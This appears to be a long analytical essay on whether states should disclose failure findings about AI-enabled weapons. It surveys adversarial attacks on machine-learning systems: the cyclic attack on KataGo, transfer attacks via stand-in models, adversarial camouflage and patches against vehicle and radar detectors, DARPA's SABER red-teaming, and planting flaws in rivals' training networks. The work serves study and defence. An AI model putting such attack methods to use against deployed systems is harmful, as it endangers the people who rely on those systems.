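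Hoffman is more pessimistic about repair, since retraining a model against one deception can leave it more open to another. He cites researchers who tried to break 13 published defences and succeeded with all of them. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and concludes that many are only partly patchable and can persist from one version to the next. These views are compatible, because retraining can stop a particular reflector from fooling a model in a particular radar image while leaving the model open to other deceptions. An update therefore devalues a finding about a single condition more than one that explains the cause of the failure.

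Finally, a recorded failure helps an enemy only if it adds something to the easier options they may already have. Zhang and colleagues found that plain static, or a slightly slower sampling rate, disrupted a speaker-recognition system more than a sophisticated attack did. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker with access to the computers will often find it more practical to hack the AI than to fool it.

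Nobody can yet reliably estimate q for a real weapon. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the SABER programme, states that most demonstrations have been in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model.

### Looking for weaknesses before a war

A state has reason to look before a battle for findings that are valuable and hard to get during one, an argument Hoffman makes about cyber defence. An attacker must know a specific flaw in a machine-learning system to deceive it reliably. Researchers at Skylight Cyber used public information to find one in Cylance, a commercial antivirus product. When they added certain strings of characters to 384 malicious files, the product passed 84% of them as safe. (Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had soon fixed the flaw.) But a government's most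 important defences are not on sale, and probing them may alert their owner. The attacker's best chance may be to break into the network where developers are still training the system, then steal the data or the model, or plant a flaw. It has to do this long before it knows whether there will be a war.

The defender has a similar motive to break into its rival's networks. It cannot train a system against every possible deception, so it will want to know which ones the rival has prepared. Each side may therefore break into the other's computers for what it regards as defensive reasons. A state that discovers an intruder in its training network has no quick way to tell whether the intruder has found a fatal flaw, and in a crisis it may assume so.

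Hoffman calls this forecast speculative and presents it as a worst case. It assumes that machine learning will become good enough for states to rely on but can still be fooled. The pressure on attackers weakens if systems stay so fragile that they can be beaten without inside knowledge, but not if systems become robust, because sabotage during development may then be the only way to attack them.

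Hoffman suggests only in his conclusion that the same incentives might apply to other strategic uses of AI. The argument is stronger for weapons because chances to practise are scarce, but the difficulty of creating the condition that causes the failure in the field weakens it. Where the argument holds, a file of failure findings would be an obvious target for theft, since it describes flaws that an intruder would otherwise have to work out from the model.

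Such knowledge also becomes outdated. Hoffman expects attacks tailored to one configuration of a system to work only for a short time, which in a crisis creates a temptation to use them while they still work. The same would apply to a finding that a state had shared voluntarily, because its rival would know that the state was probably working on a repair and that the weakness would be most useful if exploited soon.

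## How much does a known failure help an attacker in experiments?

No public experiment seems to have compared an army's attacks on a rival's recogniser with and without the rival's test records. The closest substitute is from the board game Go. Researchers found a weakness in a program far stronger than any human, and an amateur who had studied their results then beat the program without a computer's help. Go is very different from a battlefield, but the researchers could play thousands of games and record how much effort the search for the weakness took.

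### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, which appeared in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and it plays better the more positions it examines. At 4,096 positions per move it is already much stronger than the best humans.

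Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could submit any position and get KataGo's response, but it could not read KataGo's parameters. Researchers call this grey-box access. An army would have similar access if it captured a working weapon but could not extract the software.

Wang and colleagues began with KataGo's search switched off. The attacking program learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under KataGo's scoring rules. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games. They then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

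When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired version, the attacking program found a different weakness. The program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacking program is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs.

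Finding the cyclic weakness took about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, but using it takes far less. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023), the amateur who beat KataGo was Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team. He studied records of the attacking program's games and then played unaided. On a public Go server he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

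Pelrine learned from the game records roughly what an enemy would learn from a failure finding: the condition, the error and the program's misplaced confidence. Before that, KataGo had been in wide public use for three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Pelrine was unusually well prepared, since he knew the game well and worked with the people who made the discovery, but other players have since used cyclic attacks too. The larger difference from war is that an attacker in Go can play as many games as it wants, on a board that both sides can see perfectly.

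### Other programs and other versions

Wang and colleagues also ran their attacking program, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are high for a program that loses to amateurs, but far below its win rate against KataGo. The program plans by predicting KataGo's replies, and its predictions are wrong for other opponents. Pelrine could adapt as he played, and he beat Leela Zero while it examined 100,000 positions per move. Other people have used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

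So the exact method for beating one program worked poorly against others, but understanding the weakness helped a lot. If military recognisers behave similarly, a one-line explanation of why a system fails could put more weapons at risk than the test images would. But Go programs may be an extreme case, because most of them learn in much the same way, by playing against themselves.

An attack's success can also vary between versions of the same program. An attack trained against the newest KataGo worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an even earlier one. An attack trained against that earliest version did poorly against both later ones. This is some evidence that a finding about one build of a weapon may not hold for the next.

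### Repairs that held against old attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attack won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for about 1,150 more processor-days, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The retrained attacker still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

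Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the convolutional networks that most earlier programs use. They then trained new attackers against each defence. Each row below is a different attacker.

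| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
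| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used some form of cyclic attack. The exception, the 91% attacker, used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It needed 6% as much computing as KataGo's training, and the 81% attacker needed less than 5%. The repairs did make winning harder. The 81% attacker won only 4% of its games once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move.

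In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defeat them. A defender who knows the exact attack can therefore repair the system with a modest amount of computing, but an attacker who can still practise against the repaired system will probably find a variant. Few armies can practise like that against an enemy's weapon, so the repairs might last longer in war than they did in Go.

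It is less clear whether an old finding gives an attacker a head start against a repaired system. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker that began with the original cyclic attack and another that began from an earlier stage, before the attacker had discovered it. Both learned cyclic attacks on the version that had been through nine rounds of repair, and both stalled when that version searched deeply. Two training runs cannot settle the question, but here the head start seems to have helped little.

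### Attacking a model through a stand-in

An enemy who cannot query a military recogniser has to rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. To measure it, researchers compute an attack with full knowledge of a stand-in model, then test it on that model (the white-box result) and on models they treat as unseen (the black-box results).

*SAIPAS* (2025) simulated corner reflectors that cause models to misidentify targets in radar images. Attacks designed on most stand-in models succeeded less often on other models. One small network was a much better stand-in, and its attacks fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, which was higher than the white-box result. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool, whichever stand-in was used. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), also about radar, reports black-box success rates of 76.85%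 and 71.17% in tests on nine models.

The success of attacks on camera images depends heavily on how many stand-in detectors the attacker has. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), vehicle camouflage computed against a single detector kept some effect on similar detectors but lost most of it on dissimilar ones. In simulation, camouflage computed against four dissimilar detectors did much better, pushing the detector's confidence below 50% in 76.8% of cases for those four, 82.1% for convolutional networks and 80.0% for transformers.

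On these figures, an attacker with a varied set of stand-in models loses little by not knowing the target's internals, so keeping a model's parameters secret may protect it less than its owner hopes. But the stand-ins and targets were research models that probably learned from much of the same public imagery. The studies did not test a recogniser trained on classified images from an unusual sensor, which may not resemble any model an attacker has.

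An attacker also cannot tell from an average success rate whether a pattern will fool the enemy's recogniser. If the pattern fools three models in four, the enemy's could be the fourth. A failure finding for that recogniser would answer the question, and this may be the finding's main value to a rival that already has good stand-in models.

### What a random pattern achieves

Some of an attack's success comes from cluttering the image, which requires no knowledge of the model. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used full knowledge of a detector that finds cars in overhead images to compute patterns, then inserted either these or random patterns into the images. The detector's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, was 56% on untouched images. It fell to 20% with a random pattern on the car's roof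 and to 6% with a computed one.

A random sheet on the car's roof lowered the detector's average precision by about 70% as much as a computed one did. For sheets on the ground on either side of the car, the figure was a little over a third. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed designs. Their figures for the detector's confidence support this, since the computed roof pattern reduced confidence by 73% and the random one by 29%, but the average precision results for the roof do not.

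Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light cut the same detector's average precision from 56% to 34% on images no attacker had altered. The Air Force's missile-spotting program and Maven also failed in ordinary conditions, with no enemy trying to fool them. A rival who learned of such a failure would not need a computed pattern to exploit it.

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) tested car paintwork in a simulator, scoring a detector from 0 (it never finds the car) to 1 (it always does). From a fixed camera, the detector scored 1 on an ordinary car in all nine weather and lighting conditions. It also scored 1 on a randomly patterned car at noon in clear weather, but it scored 0 on that car at night and 0.03 in heavy rain. An enemy who knew only that the detector struggled with odd paintwork in the dark could have hidden the car.

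### Angle, distance and movement

Most published success rates come from a favourable camera position. To find out how much this matters, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of object, detector, weather, camera path and attack method. In 14, the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attacks succeeded in 40 of the other 86, or 46.5%, although the researchers had computed each one against the same detector and in the same conditions used to score it.

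The attacks' success rate depended strongly on the camera's path. It was 78% for a fixed, raised camera, 65% for one circling close to the object, 45% for a wider circle, 41% for a fixed camera in front, and 20% for a camera flying past, the path most like a reconnaissance drone's. The type of object mattered even more. Attacks hid the bus in eight of ten cases, the car in four of eight, and the pedestrian in one of ten. The detector and the weather made no statistically significant difference, but there were too few cases per setting to rule out moderate effects, and the attacker always knew the weather in advance.

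Real paintwork cannot change with the conditions, so Phute and colleagues also tested single patterns on a car. Their own pattern, computed against the detector being tested, hid the car completely from a fixed camera in all nine weather and lighting conditions. It did very little against a camera flying past, where the detector scored 0.78 on the painted car and 0.89 on the ordinary one. They also tested three patterns that earlier studies had designed for other detectors. One hid the car in every weather condition, the other two failed at noon in clear weather, and none hid it reliably from a moving camera.

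*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that, in simulation, an attacker's camouflage worked better when the camera viewed the vehicle from above than from low angles. At low angles, the camera could see the tyres, which a paint pattern does not cover and which help the detector recognise a vehicle.

### Toy cars and real ones

Few "physical" tests use a full-sized vehicle. *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 scale model car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto printed models 180 mm long. It reported success in every case, but on so few images that its researchers considered the standard detection score unreliable. If there were ten images, for example, ten successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

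The physical tests in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* also used a scaled-down vehicle. Indoor tests on a scale model leave out mud, glare, vibration and most of the distance, so camouflage that fools a detector there could still fail on a full-sized vehicle outdoors.

Woo and Lee report outdoor results with real cars, which they credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The cars had printed sheets on the roof or on the ground nearby. The researchers filmed a car park from a drone at about 60 metres and a street from about 40 metres up, which is slightly higher than the 100 feet (30 metres) above which Zhang and colleagues' patterns stopped working. On the street, a sheet on the roof reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, so the attack still worked outdoors. In the car park, the detector kept between 21% and 75% of its confidence,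 depending on the car and the light.

Sheets around the car had worked best in simulation, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, but outdoors they cut it by only 25% to 57%. Woo and Lee suggest that such sheets depend on precise placement relative to the car, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with it. An attacker who trusted the simulation would have chosen the wrong method, but could have found the right one in a rival's records of real flight tests. That is a reason to treat field results as more sensitive than laboratory results on the same system.

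The studies do not show how these attacks would work against a fielded weapon. Du and colleagues knew everything about the detector, owned the cars and could arrange the sheets undisturbed. The tests involved only one detector and a handful of vehicles.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA designed its SABER programme to measure what laboratory studies leave out. The programme's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published attack results as an upper limit on what an enemy could achieve. Most of the published studies give the attacker access to the model and control of its input, and they test single images, whereas a real sensor moves and the light changes.

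DARPA plans two exercises of nine months each. In one, a red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. In the first month of each exercise, the red team runs an experiment with only existing tools to set a baseline. Further experiments in months three, six and nine use tools that contractors have developed. The red team may use printed objects, computer intrusion or electronic interference with sensors, as long as the attack affects the AI. DARPA will score the red team's performance, cost and speed.

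Under the call, the red team would receive no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters before attacking. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), issued less than three weeks later, describes a broader experiment. The red team will have white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which appears to mean no access. It will receive different amounts of information about the system so that DARPA can examine the effect of that information. The target may use several sensors at once, and a person will supervise it.

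If DARPA varies the information it gives the red team and keeps the vehicle, course and tools the same, it could come close to measuring what a rival would gain from a leak. But the red team will learn from each experiment, so an improvement between months three and nine could come from better tools, more information or its own earlier findings. Separating these causes would require a red team that was new to the system. Another limit is that DARPA plans to vary access to the system, which is not quite the same as giving the red team a list of recorded failures.

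No results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced its own two-year, $4 million contract in May. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, four months of planning come before the ground-vehicle exercise. If the schedule began around the time of those announcements, the exercise would end in the first half of 2027. The programme is classified Secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the most useful numbers may never be released. An enemy could use a table of how much each kind of access improves an attack to decide what to steal first.

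DARPA's programme web page, *SABER*, states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Public research up to late 2026 does not contradict that statement for military systems. The newer vehicle and radar studies took place in simulators or on small models, and the outdoor test with real cars was not an operation against somebody else's system. Secret tests may have gone further. Outside the military, the statement would be too strong, since the KataGo bot that Pelrine beat was running on a public server under somebody else's control. Combinations of methods, such as interfering with one sensor while a decoy fools another, remain the least tested. DARPA's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, has described them as not yet fully explored.

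## Do rivals learn of weapon failures without being told?

DARPA can decide how much its red team knows before an exercise, but not how hard a real enemy will look for weaknesses. States have learned where each other's weapons fail by spying, testing captured equipment, watching battles and listening to officials' public statements. The more a rival can learn in these ways, the less it would gain from a disclosed finding. Most of the well-documented cases involve weapons without AI, so they are better evidence of how fast a determined enemy learns than of what it could learn about a target recogniser.

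### A spy in a Moscow radar institute

The closest recorded case of one state reading another's failure findings is that of Adolf Tolkachev, a systems designer at a Moscow radar institute who spied for the CIA. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) recounts the case from the agency's files. Tolkachev's first secret letters, in September 1978, included the results of performance tests on new Soviet aircraft radars. In April 1980 an internal CIA memorandum called his information on jam-proofing tests of Soviet fighter radars "unique", because years of effort with satellites and intercepted signals had not produced any. Such tests record which kinds of interference a radar can and cannot withstand, and an engineer designing a jammer would presumably start with the kinds it cannot.

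American military analysts said in May 1979 that Tolkachev's material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". That December the Defense Department credited him with making the Air Force change course entirely on a multimillion-dollar electronics project for a new fighter. CIA's *The Billion Dollar Spy*, a review of a book about the case by the journalist David E. Hoffman, gives an Air Force estimate of roughly $2 billion in research and development saved by mid-1980. According to The Washington Times (2015), this was an informal answer, and the Air Force said only that the savings were "somewhere in the neighborhood of" that sum. An eyewitness account published by AFCEA puts the savings at more than a billion dollars. All these figures come from people who used the material or admired the operation, and they can't be checked against what would have happened without it.

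A July 1980 memorandum predicted that even if the Soviets discovered the spying, the information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years, the time they would need to design, test and deploy replacements. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and a Pentagon task force kept using his material until about 1990. The two countries never fought a war, so it is unknown whether the resulting American equipment would have beaten Soviet radars in one.

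If Moscow had handed over the same test results, Washington would have gained data it did not expect to get by technical means for many years, if ever, but it might not have believed them. Tolkachev first approached the CIA in January 1977, and no officer spoke to him until March 1978, because headquarters feared he was a false volunteer working for the KGB. Experts then had to vet his information before defence planners could use it, as AFCEA's eyewitness recalls. Their task was easier because everything the Americans could check agreed with what they already had from photographs and intercepted communications. A state would have to vet a finding volunteered by a rival in the same way, and if it knew little about the weapon, it would have nothing to check the finding against.

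### Flying the enemy's fighter

Intelligence agencies routinely study enemy equipment, a practice they call "foreign military exploitation", according to the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”*. The best-known example is a MiG-21, then one of the most advanced Soviet fighters, that the Iraqi pilot Munir Radfa flew to Israel when he defected in August 1966. Israel lent the aircraft to the United States in January 1968. American pilots flew it more than 100 times over about 90 days, according to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*.

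The resulting report, the Foreign Technology Division's *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969), was secret at the time. Much of it takes the form of failure findings, each with a condition and a fault:

| Condition | Fault in the MiG-21 |
|---|---|
| Below 15,000 feet, at 595 knots or 0.98 times the speed of sound | Shook too violently to be usable as a weapon |
| Turns harder than 3 g | Gunsight could not track a target |
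| An attacker within a 50-degree cone behind the tail | Pilot could not see it |
| Electronic jamming, or chaff (radar-reflecting strips) | Ranging radar was susceptible |
| Throttle moved from idle to full power on the ground | Engine took 14 seconds to respond |
| Afterburner switched on or off above 15,000 feet | White puff of unburned fuel marked the aircraft's position |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010) describes the advice to pilots that followed from the MiG's faults. Crews of the F-4, the main American fighter, could control a fight below 15,000 feet, where they could outrun the MiG. They were advised to approach through its blind cone, use climbs and dives, and avoid long turning fights, because the MiG turned more tightly. Pilots of the F-105, an American fighter-bomber, were advised to hit once and leave.

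It is hard to say how much the MiG tests helped. In the late 1960s MiG-21s shot down more F-4s and F-105s than they lost to American aircraft. By the end of the war the Air Force had shot down 137 MiGs of all types and lost 65 aircraft to them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircrews deserve most of the credit, but the tests "surely contributed". The Navy improved far more. Its ratio of kills to losses rose from 2.42 to 12.5 when air strikes on North Vietnam resumed in 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right*, which reports these figures, credits mainly the Navy's new fighter school but allows for "other contributing factors". The Navy probably improved more because its pilots practiced against the school's instructors, who flew aircraft that imitated MiGs. Both services had taken part in the MiG tests, so the test data cannot explain the difference.

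The report's abstract also suggests that the tests taught American pilots little new. The results basically agreed with published estimates, and the tests "confirmed and revalidated" the manoeuvres that pilots already used against the MiG-21. A Soviet disclosure of the same faults would therefore have added confidence and some exact numbers. The United States was always likely to obtain a MiG-21 anyway, because 18 air forces flew the type and there were about 2,300 aircraft worldwide by the report's count.

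The MiGs' faults lasted because they came from the airframe, engine and cockpit, which are slow to change. In the Air Force's last MiG kill of the war, in January 1973, the crew followed advice from tests flown almost five years earlier. But North Vietnamese commanders knew the aircraft's limits and planned around them, using MiGs mainly for ambushes. In 80% of their air-to-air kills, the victims did not know they were under attack. An owner that knows where its weapon fails can often keep it out of those conditions, which makes the enemy's knowledge of the failure less useful.

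An owner that knows it has lost a weapon can also change it. On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a newer fighter, the MiG-25, to Japan. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *MiG-25 Foxbat Special Equipment Exploitation Report* (1976) gave preliminary results eighteen days later. The Soviets began re-equipping the aircraft, at a cost that American specialists reportedly put at $3 billion. According to Royden, Tolkachev heard that figure on the Voice of America and quoted it to the CIA when he argued for higher pay. He thought he deserved more because he had given the CIA information on the new equipment, so the agency had learned about the repair too.

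Capturing an AI-enabled weapon would differ in both respects. The owner could retrain the model far sooner than it could redesign an aircraft. But the captor could run thousands of images through a working recogniser and record its outputs, much as Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's moves, and might find failures that the owner's testers had missed.

### Excalibur under jamming

An enemy under fire can learn of a weapon's failures without stealing anything. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS and uses no AI. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments described by the Washington Post in May 2024 (reprinted by the Sun Journal), more than 50% of the shells hit their targets early in 2023, but the rate dropped below 10% over the next several months because of Russian GPS jamming. The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the assessments, gunners fired far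 fewer shells in the later period and many landed unobserved.

Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a congressional subcommittee of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, citing Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. The two accounts give similar final rates but differ on how quickly the rate fell, perhaps because they count different units or dates.

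The United States stopped supplying Excalibur about six months before the Post's report, after Ukraine had reported the problem. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using the shell by then, partly because each round needed special programming, which was slow. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv got no response to its feedback on the shell. An American official said that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some precision weapons, and that fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

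The evidence of a repair is better for JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs that also relies on GPS. Ukraine first used it in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making bombs miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. The repair seems to have helped for about two months, although the bombs still hit more than 60% of the time for much of the year.

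If the United States had published its own tests of Excalibur under jamming before the war, the results could at most have saved Russia the time it took to adapt, which was six weeks on Patt's figures and several months on the Ukrainian ones. Russian engineers already knew that jamming disrupts GPS, and their army had the equipment to do it. But even a few weeks were worth protecting, because during that time the shell was destroying guns and armoured vehicles 15 to 24 miles away. Patt says that a new weapon in Ukraine works at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

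Russia also learned from leaks. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents suggesting that Russian jamming was degrading the bombs. The Post's report was also a disclosure, made because Ukrainian officials wanted attention for their needs, and the successes it reported may have been more useful to Moscow than the failures. Russia had already seen Excalibur fail, but it may not have known that nearly 90% of GBU-39s, another type of American bomb, were hitting their targets, or that the Ukrainians thought the bomb's small size made it hard to detect. Such information helps an enemy decide which weapon to work against next.

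News of a weakness also spreads beyond the two armies. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns with China, and that China watches the war in any case.

### Tyres first, remark second

Of the four routes, a public statement by an official is the most like a deliberate disclosure. But Russia learned nothing from the most quoted example, because it had already acted. On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. The picture was on social media by 3 September, and The Defense Post reproduces another post, from 8 September, showing tyres on a smaller Su-34. About a year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, spoke about AI at a Washington think tank. She called tyres on wings a "classic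 unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane from above.

Russia could have taken some encouragement from Moore's remark, because a base commander who has covered his bombers in tyres cannot test the tyres against the enemy's missiles, and a missile that misses may have missed for another reason. But Moore did not name a model or give a failure rate. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remark as confirming the site's argument from the year before about what the tyres were for. Even if that is right, it shows only what Russia intended, and neither Moore nor The War Zone says how many missiles the tyres diverted.

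Russia did not need a test record to think of putting tyres on its aircraft. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with an infrared camera, and anyone who knows that a missile compares images can guess that changing an aircraft's appearance might confuse it. According to a British intelligence report cited by The Defense Post, at least 12 Russian air bases also had silhouettes of aircraft painted on the tarmac. Tyres and paint are so cheap that a state can try both without knowing whether either works, though a detailed test finding would have shown Russia which to keep.

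Moore's own concern was speed. If it takes six months to retrain a model to see through the tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Her example can be put as a formula. If the enemy needs d days to find a new trick and the owner needs r days to retrain, and if every trick defeats the model completely, the model works for this share of the time:

d / (d + r)

If the enemy takes one day to counter the model and the owner takes about 182 days to retrain it, the model works 0.5% of the time. Using Patt's figure of two weeks for the enemy raises this to 7%, and also cutting retraining to one week raises it to 67%.

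In these terms, an owner that discloses a single finding loses only the days its rival would have spent searching in that round. Regular disclosure would do much more harm. If the owner told its rival about each new failure as its testers found it, and the rival needed one day to act on each, the 67% would drop to 12.5%. A state could perhaps accept the loss from one warning about a serious fault, but not from a standing exchange of unrepaired faults.

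### A secret both sides already had

Britain faced a similar choice in the Second World War. By 1942 its scientists knew that strips of metal foil, dropped from aircraft in large numbers, would fill a radar screen with false echoes. The strips work best at about half the radar's wavelength, so they had to be roughly 27 cm long to work against the German Würzburg radar, which used a wavelength of about 53 cm. British paratroopers had carried off parts of a Würzburg from the French coast that February. The strips, called Window, were cheap and ready to use, but the government held them back for more than a year because British radars had the same weakness and Germany could have copied the idea after a single raid.

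German engineers had already found that metal strips dropped from aircraft could jam radar. They called the strips *Düppel*, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted work on them for fear that the British, who were keeping the same secret, would hear of it. Security researchers call the independent discovery of the same flaw "rediscovery", and they have tried to measure how common it is in software.

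The Royal Air Force first used Window against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. At the old rate it would have lost about 47, so the strips may have saved some 35 aircraft. The advantage shrank quickly. The Germans sent up day fighters whose pilots hunted by eye in the light of fires and searchlights, and on 23 August the RAF lost 56 of 727 aircraft sent to Berlin, nearly 8%. Berlin was further away and well defended, so the two raids are not a fair comparison, but heavy losses had returned within a month. By early 1944 many German night fighters had a new radar on a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. German bombers were also dropping their own strips over England.

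German scientists would have learned nothing about radar from a British disclosure in 1942. The disclosure might still have hurt Britain, because Göring could no longer have justified restricting the work, and his engineers might have had the new radar ready before Hamburg. Secrecy preserved the surprise even though the Germans already knew of the weakness, but it also meant that British crews flew for more than a year without a protection that worked.

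### Weapons that use AI

Russia could see when Excalibur failed, because the shell landed in the wrong place. An enemy can see some AI failures in the same way, such as a strike on a decoy, but it sees nothing when a recogniser overlooks a target. The driver of a truck that nobody attacks cannot tell whether the software missed it, the drone's camera was pointing elsewhere or a human decided to spare it. An enemy therefore learns much more from combat about false alarms than about missed targets, so it would learn more from a disclosed finding about missed targets.

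AI guidance also makes some of what an enemy has learned useless. In the summer of 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units' hit rate with the small racing drones both sides use as bombs had fallen to between 30% and 50%, mainly because of jamming, and predicted about 80% for drones steered by AI, the Christian Science Monitor reported that November. If a drone no longer needs a radio link to its pilot, the enemy can't stop it by jamming the link and must look for ways to fool the camera. Quick changes to drones also help without AI. According to Patt, Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% efficiency, while those that relied on companies to do it struggled to reach 20%.

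The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used AI on a much larger scale. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, inside the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is too frequent to fit Hoffman's argument, which assumes that armies rarely encounter an autonomous weapon and so seldom get to practise against it. Iran could compare what the Americans hit with what it had hidden, moved or faked. But it could not tell whether a target came from the software, human analysts or older lists, so a decoy that drew a strike might have fooled a person rather than the software.

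Anything Iran did learn may soon be out of date. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release, which is less time than the campaign lasted. Adopting models this quickly makes a rival's knowledge outdated, but it also leaves less time for testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators stop trusting a model whose failure modes nobody has mapped. If nobody has mapped them, the Pentagon may have no finding to disclose, and the enemy could find a failure first.

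When a military system is built on a commercial model, a rival can also get an account and test the public version itself. Some test results are already published. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models of the time gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and, at worst, made up details about nonexistent things 94% of the time. Newer models will have different rates, but a rival can measure those too. It cannot open an account on Maven, which has classified sensor feeds and target lists. To learn which targets Maven overlooks, Iran would still need a spy, a leak or the Pentagon's own test records.

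## Does secrecy protect a weapon better than disclosure and repair?

The Pentagon could keep its test records secret to try to keep a rival from learning which targets Maven overlooks. Many computer security specialists distrust secrecy because, in their experience, outsiders find many serious flaws anyway, and owners repair a flaw sooner once it is public. But an enemy gets fewer chances to attack a weapon than to attack a website, and a weapon is harder to fix.

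### A cipher the enemy may capture

The distrust of secrecy began with military ciphers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for them. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, has to stay secret. Civilian encryption now follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers publish their algorithms, invite attacks and rely on the algorithms that survive.

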